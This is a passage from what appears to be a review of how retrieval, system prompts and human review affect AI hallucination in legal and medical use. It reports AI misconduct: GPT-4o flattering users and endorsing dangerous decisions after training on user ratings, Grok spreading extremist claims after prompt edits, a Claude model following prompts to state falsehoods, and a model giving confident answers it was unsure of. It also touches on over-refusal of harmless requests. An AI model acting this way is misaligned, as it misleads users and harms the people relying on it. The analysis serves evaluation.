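| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 41.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Embedding, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
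| Embedding, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 13.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Embedding, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Embedding, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

The system with the lowest benchmark rate, 8.3%, reached 33.8% on new questions about the same code. The 8.3% may also be too low. Das and colleagues separately count answers that contradict the evidence, which should be a subset of the answers counted in the table. But for this system on the civil code they report 16.6%, twice the broader figure, so the two counts can't both come from the same comparison.

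Neither search method was consistently better. With GPT-5, switching from keyword to embedding search raised the error rate on the GDPR benchmark from 20.1% to 36.2%. With Llama on the civil code, the same switch lowered it from 45.8% to 32.1%. A developer therefore has to test the search method and the model together.

Scoring whole answers also penalizes long ones. On the GDPR benchmark, GPT-5 with keyword search had almost the same error rate per answer as Mixtral with embedding search, although only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were faulty, compared with 4.7% of Mixtral's. GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer, while Mixtral made 6. Most faulty answers contained a single faulty claim, which may be harder for a reader to spot than errors throughout an answer.

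Questions with a false premise caused trouble here, as they did in medicine. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. In the expert's GDPR set, GPT-5 with keyword search gave faulty answers to 15.6% of general research questions and 30.8% of those with a false premise. Retrieval does little to prevent this kind of error because a law seldom lists what it doesn't require, so the model has to infer from the lack of a provision that the user is mistaken.

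All eight systems used retrieval and the study didn't vary their instructions, so it can't show how many errors either one prevents.

Systems that plan their own searches have not removed the problem. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of search procedures and models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese law. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89% of its runs. That figure isn't comparable with the rates above, because the team looked for 27 types of error and checked each run's reasoning and searches as well as its answer. They also kept closed questions only if six other models had failed them in every attempt.

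Their most useful result is that, on average, 68% of the runs that correctly answered a closed question still made at least one legal error along the way, such as misstating a rule or leaving out an exception. A lawyer who relied on the reasoning in a memo could repeat the error even though the conclusion was right. Better search procedures mainly reduced mistakes in planning and in using the search tools. GPT-5.4 made such mistakes in 46% of runs under one procedure and 67% under another, but it made errors of law in about 90% of runs under both.

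### The same questions with and without the source

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. They gave three models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. The system prompt always told the model to act as a Japanese legal expert and rely on Japanese law. One version also contained sample questions and answers from earlier exams, and another added the text of the relevant statutes. Seven law faculty members graded the essays from 0 to 100, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent the models mentioned.

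| Model | Grade without statutes | Grade with statutes | False citations without | False citations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 17.6 | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.4 | 37.1 | 17.6% | 5.1% |

The statutes helped Claude most. It made more citations with them than without them, but its false citations fell from 53 to 18. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. The prompts assigned the expert role throughout, which evidently did not prevent false citations.

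Adding sample answers to the prompt, but not the statutes, had a very different effect on Claude. Its average grade rose from 22.3 to 30.4, but its false citations also rose, from 21 to 53, as it cited about twice as much. The samples showed Claude what good answers look like, including that they cite a lot of law, but not which law was relevant.

Supplying the statutes also did not solve every problem. Among the essays that graders commented on, 11 of the 32 written without the statutes drew complaints about missing or wrong statutes, compared with 6 of the 36 written with them. Complaints that an essay applied the law poorly to the facts fell less, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The models also needed precedents, which the prompt did not supply. Across all the essays, 66.9% of the cited precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the cited laws.

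A person selected the right statutes in advance, so the experiment skipped the search and selection steps. A system that performed those steps automatically would probably do worse with the same models. The three models date from 2024 and 2025. With 21 questions, differences of about one point in the average grade mean little.

In medicine, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025 and reported the following reductions in hallucinations. (A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links, such as which drug treats which disease.)

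| Method | Studies | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 18 | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs | 12 | 25–45% |
| The model checks its own answer | 10 | 20–35% |
| Specialized training | 10 | 15–25% |
| Review by human experts | 7 | 85–95% |

Retrieval and knowledge graphs have higher ranges than self-checking, which fits the argument for independent sources. But the ranges overlap, and they come from studies with different models, tasks and definitions of a hallucination. A 50% reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 4% to 2%. Basu and Huynh judged the results too varied to pool in a meta-analysis. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Seven of the 44 were reviews, so some experiments may be counted more than once.

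The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing. It also lists a 20–40% reduction for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke errors, but the abstract describes the same range as an improvement in detecting hallucinations. Finding an error during a test doesn't remove it from the next answer. The table is therefore a rough guide to which methods look promising, and an operator shouldn't multiply its percentages together to predict the effect of using several at once.

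Retrieval has limits in medicine as well. The reviewed studies reported difficulty finding material on rare conditions, where a model's own knowledge is also weakest. One study warned that a system can quote accurate material and still reinforce a patient's misconception.

### "Answer only from these documents"

Operators often combine retrieval with an instruction to rely on the retrieved text. To separate the two effects, a test would need four versions: documents only, instruction only, both, and neither. None of the legal or medical studies above covers all four.

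Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, tested part of this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of general questions. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages if it was confident its answer was correct, and otherwise to say "I don't know". The team then trained the models to follow that rule better by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones more heavily when the model was confident, and rewarding abstention on questions the model usually got wrong. One can calculate the results per 100 questions, averaged over the three sets, from the reported scores.

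| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction alone | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Llama, after training | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Qwen, instruction alone | 39 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen, after training | 40 | 19 | 41 |

With the instruction alone, nearly half of the answers given were wrong, even though the models had the passages and were allowed to abstain. Training roughly halved the wrong answers without reducing the right ones, so much of the problem lay in how the models used the passages and judged their own answers. The passages didn't make the models well calibrated either. When confidence was measured by the probabilities of the words in each answer, Llama's expected calibration error before training ranged from 0.15 on trivia to 0.43 on questions that require combining several passages. These are small models, and larger ones may follow the instruction much better.

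A model can fail to stay within a document even when it has the whole text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models full decisions of New York's highest court, each with a one-line claim about it. A minimal system prompt defined the task of labeling each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 97% on 3,396 claims, most of which a model had written to be subtly wrong.

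The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of those that the decision didn't address. Llama 3.3 70B raised the second figure considerably by accepting 49% of such claims, while the other six models averaged about 10%. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the fewest, 3.7%, but it may have had an advantage because it had extracted the examples on which the claims were modeled. To establish that a decision doesn't address a claim, a model has to check the whole text, whereas it can detect a contradiction from a single sentence.

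In the hardest cases, the models' own legal knowledge seems to have caused errors. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law. Many models marked the claim as supported, evidently because of their own knowledge of what that law covers. That knowledge was correct, so the error is fairly harmless. Relying on such knowledge is dangerous when the law is out of date or belongs to another state, and a user who sees the citation will assume that the point comes from the decision.

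### When the right authority is missing

Most tests of legal AI include the correct answer among the options, but a search may return nothing that fits. Demir tested this situation in October 2026 with 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what the cited court held. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is correct, and for 1,670 excerpts replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case. The instruction was in the same chat message as the excerpt and the options.

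The test compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", a type first released in September 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each option instead of producing text.

| Model | Type | Picks a wrong holding when the right one is missing | Picks "none" when the right one is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1% | 2.8% |
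| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Most of these models are recent, but the language models are mostly small and inexpensive, and Demir ran those that can reason at their lowest reasoning setting above none. All the models had an explicit option to abstain. When the correct holding was missing, four of the six models in the table still chose a wrong one more often than they abstained. Gemini and Jev abstained in most of these cases, but Jev also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings.

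Demir then tried using a decision model as a second opinion. The system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the question to a person. On 3,720 of the excerpts, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. It also raised unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding had been there all along, from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs k times as much as an unnecessary review, the check pays when

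9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0,

or when k is above about 1.1. Most lawyers would presumably put the cost of a wrong citation much higher than that. The decision model added only about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

This works because the two models often fail on different questions. Demir and Canbaz found the same pattern: all seven of their models failed on only eight of the 3,396 claims. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong holding. After the check, more than 9% of the excerpts still ended in a wrong citation, so someone still has to read the case.

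### Automatic citation checkers

A citation checker compares a model's finished answer with an independent source. Liu and colleagues built a test for such checkers from 1,000 excerpts of real appellate briefs and 300 model-written summaries of what courts had decided. They planted errors in half of the excerpts, including nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings.

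They ran several models both without tools and as agents that could take up to 30 steps to search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with similar tools. Recall is the share of errors the checker found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 43.5% | 25.3% |
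| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search raised GPT-5's recall by 26 points, one of the clearest measurements here of how access to sources helps the same model. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 with search would find about 84 and raise roughly 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise roughly 20. A law clerk who has to catch every error might prefer GPT-5 with search, but a lawyer with a long brief and little time might ignore most of its warnings. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of the brief excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false in a careful brief with few errors.

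Gemini's precision fell when it gained access to search, because it often treated a missing record as proof that a case was fabricated. The test set had 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5's rate was lower, at 25.0%, partly because it went on to search elsewhere.

Incomplete sources also limited the best checkers. With search, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Official page numbers are often available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. Half of the excerpts had two citations or fewer, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000.

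The checkers did find more than ten genuine citation mistakes in the original briefs, all of which were filed before 2022. A checker's usefulness depends heavily on the database it searches. CanLII, a free public database, covers nearly all Canadian court decisions since 2001, so failing to find a recent Canadian case there is good evidence that it doesn't exist. In the United States, a case missing from a free database may just be behind a paywall.

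## Observation of deployed assistants and their system prompts

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote short system prompts themselves. Companies write much longer ones for their products and change them without telling users. Outsiders learn about these prompts from leaks, from the few that companies publish, and from incidents in which an assistant's behavior suddenly changed.

### What 407 prompts contain

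Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. They gathered the files between June 17 and July 11, 2026, from four public collections, which consisted mostly of text that people had extracted from products or reconstructed. Only 31 files came from a vendor's own publications, all Anthropic's. Excluding near-duplicates leaves about 370 prompts.

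A program split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and assigned each block to one purpose, based on its words. Tools and procedures took up 58% of the words, formatting and style 12.4%, memory 7.4% and safety policy 5.4%. These shares are rough, since the program mislabeled 13 of the 48 blocks that were checked, including two of the six it had called safety policy. The shares also depend on the mix of products. One of the researchers classified the files by hand and found that 152 of the 155 prompts for chat assistants had a cautious or truth-seeking stance, while every prompt for a coding agent was purely operational.

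The most forceful lines are also mainly operational. Of 4,725 lines containing words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concerned tools, 229 hallucination or accuracy, and 56 harmful content. In these lines, vendors insist on accuracy about four times as often as on avoiding harm. They seem to write less about abstaining when the assistant is uncertain. Of roughly 2,500 lines about refusing or being unable to do something, the program linked only 20 to uncertainty, although it couldn't classify about four-fifths of them.

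Long prompts can also contain conflicting instructions. In 286 of the files, the program found requests for both brevity and thoroughness. These may apply to different situations, so the prompts don't necessarily contradict themselves. But Giskard's tests found that asking for brevity can make a model less likely to correct a false premise, so operators have good reason to check which request the model follows.

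Patsakis and colleagues could compare five leaked Claude prompts with the versions that Anthropic had published for the same models.

| Average of five Claude prompts | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

Multiplying these averages gives about 1,060 words of safety policy in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. Safety policy is a small share of the leaked prompts because they also contain far more text about tools. In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the published version's five-word sequences, so those leaks are probably largely genuine. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 38%.

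Word counts can't measure how much each line influences the model. One sentence about doses could matter more than ten pages about file formats, and the study didn't test any model's behavior.

### What Claude's published prompts say

Anthropic dates the prompts it publishes and keeps the old ones online. But Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions. Businesses that use Claude through the API don't get these prompts.

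Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has three versions, dated July 24, October 30 and November 9. The latest covers uncertainty, law and medicine as follows:

- Uncertainty: If Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it should say so and suggest turning on web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't check.
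- Legal and financial questions: Claude should provide the facts that people need to decide for themselves, rather than confident recommendations, and mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor.
- Children's over-the-counter medicines: Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if it has neither, find the product's label online, and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should give no dose from memory and refer the person to the package, a pharmacist or a doctor.

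The first two rules give Claude no confidence threshold. The medicine rule is much more precise. It specifies which source Claude should use and when it should abstain, regardless of how confident it is. But it applies only when the user says explicitly that the medicine is for a child. Anthropic added the rule between July 24 and October 30, without giving a reason or any figures on dosing errors before and after.

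A leaked instruction applies the same approach to a wider range of questions. According to *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unverified comparison of two Claude prompts, Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." If the leak is genuine, Anthropic doesn't rely on the model to recognize when its knowledge is out of date.

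The Opus 5 prompt also asks for brief answers with brief caveats, which might have the side effect that Giskard found. It mentions a reminder that Anthropic can attach to the user's message in a long conversation to help Claude keep to its instructions. Luthra's tests suggest why that could be useful.

### Signs that these prompts work

Some effects of a new prompt are easy to see. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 prompt, dated September 1, included an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the character as Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude declined in almost the same words as the example and drew a skateboarding axolotl.

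This was one trial, with a request copied from the prompt, but it shows how closely a model can follow an example. An Anthropic employee says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples tend to constrain the company's newest models, which work better with a shorter prompt. Anthropic therefore removed most of the instructions from its coding tool's prompt.

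Stronger evidence comes from a comparison that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single requests and longer conversations, compared with using it through the API with no system prompt. Because the model was the same, the prompt is the most likely cause. As in the controlled tests, an operator would also need to know how many more harmless requests the prompt makes the model refuse.

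The same document reports a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. An instruction to admit uncertainty therefore targets a real weakness, though it may not fix it.

Following a system prompt can also go against the user's interests. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Mythos 5.1 was in some situations more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts instructing it to state falsehoods.

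### Apple's news summaries

In August 2024, people looking through a test version of Apple's Mac software found the prompts for its new AI features. The prompt for a feature that helped users reply to email included the lines "Do not hallucinate" and "Do not make up factual information."

Another Apple feature summarized notifications, including news alerts. In December 2024, the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January 2025, another summary named the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before he had played the final. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. On January 16, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its phone software, and it extended the suspension to other users later that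 month.

This episode shows that Apple put an instruction not to hallucinate in one product and still released another with serious factual errors. It doesn't prove that the instruction is useless, though people often cite it as proof. The instruction was in the email prompt, and nobody has shown that the prompt for news summaries contained it. Apple may also have changed its prompts between August and December. Even if the instruction was there, no one outside Apple knows how many false summaries the feature would have produced without it. The shortness of the summaries may also have contributed to the errors, because a model that has to fit several alerts into a few words can easily merge separate events.

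### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing dangerous decisions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Copies of the prompt that users extracted before and after the change suggest that OpenAI first instructed the model to match the user's tone and "vibe", then instructed it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

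OpenAI traced the flattery to training in an account published on May 2. It said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The old prompt may have encouraged the behavior, but OpenAI had used similar wording before the update, so the wording can't explain the sudden change.

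The effect of the new prompt is harder to judge. OpenAI said that it reduced much of the harm but published no measurements, and outsiders had little time to study the model with the new prompt before OpenAI restored the old model. OpenAI still withdrew the model, which suggests that it didn't think the prompt was enough. That fits the controlled tests of sycophancy, in which instructions helped some models much more than others. The prompt's clear advantage was speed, since OpenAI could change it on a Sunday night while it prepared to replace the model.

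### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers public posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt early on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, promised stricter reviews, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

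This is the clearest of the three cases. The behavior started within hours of the change, appeared in many unrelated conversations, and stopped once xAI removed the instruction. The company also said the prompt was the cause, and no new model came out that day.

Around July 6, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and removed the new instruction from the published prompt.

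Many observers blamed that line, but in an apology on July 12, xAI blamed a separate update, which had restored some old instructions and was active for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said that they led Grok to repeat extremist views from the posts around it, and that the underlying model hadn't changed. It also said it had found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the results, but it didn't publish those experiments.

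If xAI's account is right, the text outsiders could read led them to the wrong instruction. xAI has an interest in describing the problem as a limited mistake, and a different model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. Still, both incidents show that a few lines in a system prompt can make a deployed assistant much worse within days. They are weaker evidence that a few lines can make one much better, because telling an assistant to be accurate doesn't give it new knowledge.

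### Custom medical assistants

OpenAI lets people build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by adding instructions, documents and tools. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's store in January 2026. One creator had published 690 of them, and more than 90% had no user ratings.

Ogundoyin and colleagues tested 1,500 assistants: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. They asked each assistant a diagnostic question from a medical exam benchmark five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities.

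The average score was 0.92, but about a quarter of the assistants scored 0.8 or less. The share scoring below 0.8 was 25% among the most popular assistants, 22% in the middle group and 30% among the least popular. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which lists the middle group among the riskiest. Among the 1,000 most popular assistants, the score had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with reviews, so patients can't rely on popularity to choose a good assistant.

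Five assistants scored zero because they declined to give medical advice. The scale therefore gives abstention the lowest possible score, even though the builder may have intended it. Five replies to the same question also can't show how an assistant handles other conditions.

The team also used Gemini to compare each assistant's name, description and suggested opening questions with OpenAI's usage policies. About half of the assistants exceeded the team's cut-off for a likely violation, ranging from 54.3% of the most popular group to 33.6% of the least popular. This comparison measures how builders advertise their assistants rather than how the assistants answer.

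The study doesn't show whether builders' instructions helped, because the researchers didn't examine those instructions or put the same question to ordinary ChatGPT. They did test ten open medical models, which averaged only 0.46, but these were mostly small models from 2022 to 2024, so their lower scores probably have more to do with the models than with anyone's prompt.

### Users' own instructions

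Many users write their own custom instructions to make an assistant more truthful or less flattering. Their opinions of the results are mixed.

In one online discussion, a user said that custom instructions had no apparent effect on ChatGPT, while Claude took them too far. Claude would report a plainly true claim and then add a strained criticism of it. When asked to tell the biblical story of Balaam, it warned that the talking donkey was hard to believe, but didn't say the same about the angel or the curses. Another user hadn't found a way to reduce Claude's flattery without also giving it an "edgy" personality, which seemed to make its code worse and its probabilities less well calibrated.

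Other users were satisfied with their custom instructions. Some revised them each time an answer annoyed them, and several relied on short lists of banned phrases. Even a skeptic of custom instructions agreed that they work for tone and format. The doubts were about lines such as "double-check everything", which may make an assistant sound careful without making it check anything.

These reports fit Usama and Chang's finding that style and format prompts have the deepest effect on a model's internals. But they are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and several contributors said they had never compared answers with and without their instructions. A user could test the instructions by asking the same twenty or thirty questions several times with the setting on and several times with it off.

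### Missing text, changing models and no control group

A leaked prompt may not be the one a company uses. In February 2025, Willison found a prompt inside the coding program Windsurf that told the model it desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. A Windsurf engineer later explained that the text was only for research and was not used in the live product, so it was not evidence that a commercial product relied on emotional pressure.

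Leaks are also a poor guide to how prompts change. In the collection that Patsakis and colleagues studied, the published prompts for Claude's Sonnet models changed by an average of about 1,300 words per release, counting both additions and deletions, compared with about 15,000 for a series of leaked Claude prompts. Much of that difference probably reflects how much text each leaker extracted. Published prompts can also be incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, the model described rules that were absent from the published text and attributed them to a separate block. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version.

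The model often changes along with the prompt. Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt to suit new models, so a user who noticed better code afterward couldn't tell whether the prompt or the model was responsible. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) also describes models and products as constantly changing, so that prompts have to be updated to match.

Large numbers of real conversations don't remove this problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries, including India and Nigeria. About one response in five was high-risk when scored without its context. The rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The newer models may have given riskier advice, but OpenAI probably also changed ChatGPT's system prompt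 over those years, and people may have begun to bring it more serious questions.

Companies can separate these causes by giving randomly chosen users a new version and comparing them with everyone else. OpenAI ran such a test before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the results looked good because users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

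## Professional review: clinical trials, user studies and court records

Users' approval was a poor check on the flattering version of GPT-4o. Hospitals and law firms usually have a trained person read an assistant's output before anyone acts on it. In their review, Basu and Huynh credited this step with cutting hallucinations by 85–95%. But trials that score the decisions professionals make with an assistant have found smaller benefits, and in some, the assistant alone did better than the professionals using it.

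### What a clinician adds

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, either alone or with GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which gives the total as 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

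Later trials of physicians working with AI have had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial found that a physician with AI reliably beat the AI alone.

Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose an assistant is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The share of final answers that are right is

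a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c.

Review raises accuracy only if c ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, s is the share of right answers they spoil, and a is the assistant's accuracy before review. If the assistant is right half the time, c only has to be greater than s, but if it is right 90% of the time, c has to be more than nine times s. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones would lower accuracy from 90% to 89.5%. The review could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were the dangerous ones, because average accuracy counts all errors equally.

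*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial closer to ordinary practice, in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, a tool built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians' submissions, of up to three diagnoses each, included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. One member of the team works for the company that makes the tool. The physicians without it could not look anything up, which probably makes the gain larger than it would be in a real clinic.

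When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant. The 38.8% figure shows that doctors and models often make the same mistake independently, so agreement with a wrong suggestion is not always automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

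### Trials with planted errors

Researchers measure automation bias more directly by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

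Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the group with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show how much of the gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from missing the good advice that the other group received. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat even though it didn't prevent the lower scores.

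*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

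Errors do far less damage when they are rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with and without an image model, a different kind of system from a chat assistant. The model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, and 12 of these, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

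Total harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how often the reviewer accepts its errors. If reviewers accept half of all errors, an assistant that is wrong in 20% of cases leaves 100 uncaught errors per 1,000 cases, and one that is wrong in 2% leaves 10. A system prompt that makes errors rarer reduces harm if reviewers stay equally careful, but it may make them less careful, because someone who has just read 200 correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Trials in which half the advice is wrong can't measure that effect.

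### Why readers miss errors

A language model's wrong answers usually read as well as its right ones. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes a study by the university's communication scientists, in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The systems differed in both style and accuracy, so some users may have noticed the errors and still given the eloquent system credit for its style. But anyone using these ratings to decide which system to trust would have had no reason to prefer the accurate one.

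System prompts change style more easily than anything else, so a line asking for a warm, polished tone may make an assistant more believable without making it more accurate. In related research at Penn State, users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" in the researchers' words (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Giving users a way to verify the information restored some of their skepticism.

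A general disclaimer may have less effect. In a pre-registered experiment with 508 people, a chatbot gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A notice that its training data was uncertain had no significant effect on how credible people found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. An operator can easily add such a notice through the system prompt, but it doesn't identify which sentence the reader should check.

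Members of the public have to decide what to tell the assistant as well as what to believe. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study with 1,298 participants. People worked through ten medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with any source they chose. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those who chose their own sources. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick up a correct suggestion, and a model with a better medical benchmark score would not fix either problem.

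### Showing reasoning, confidence and sources

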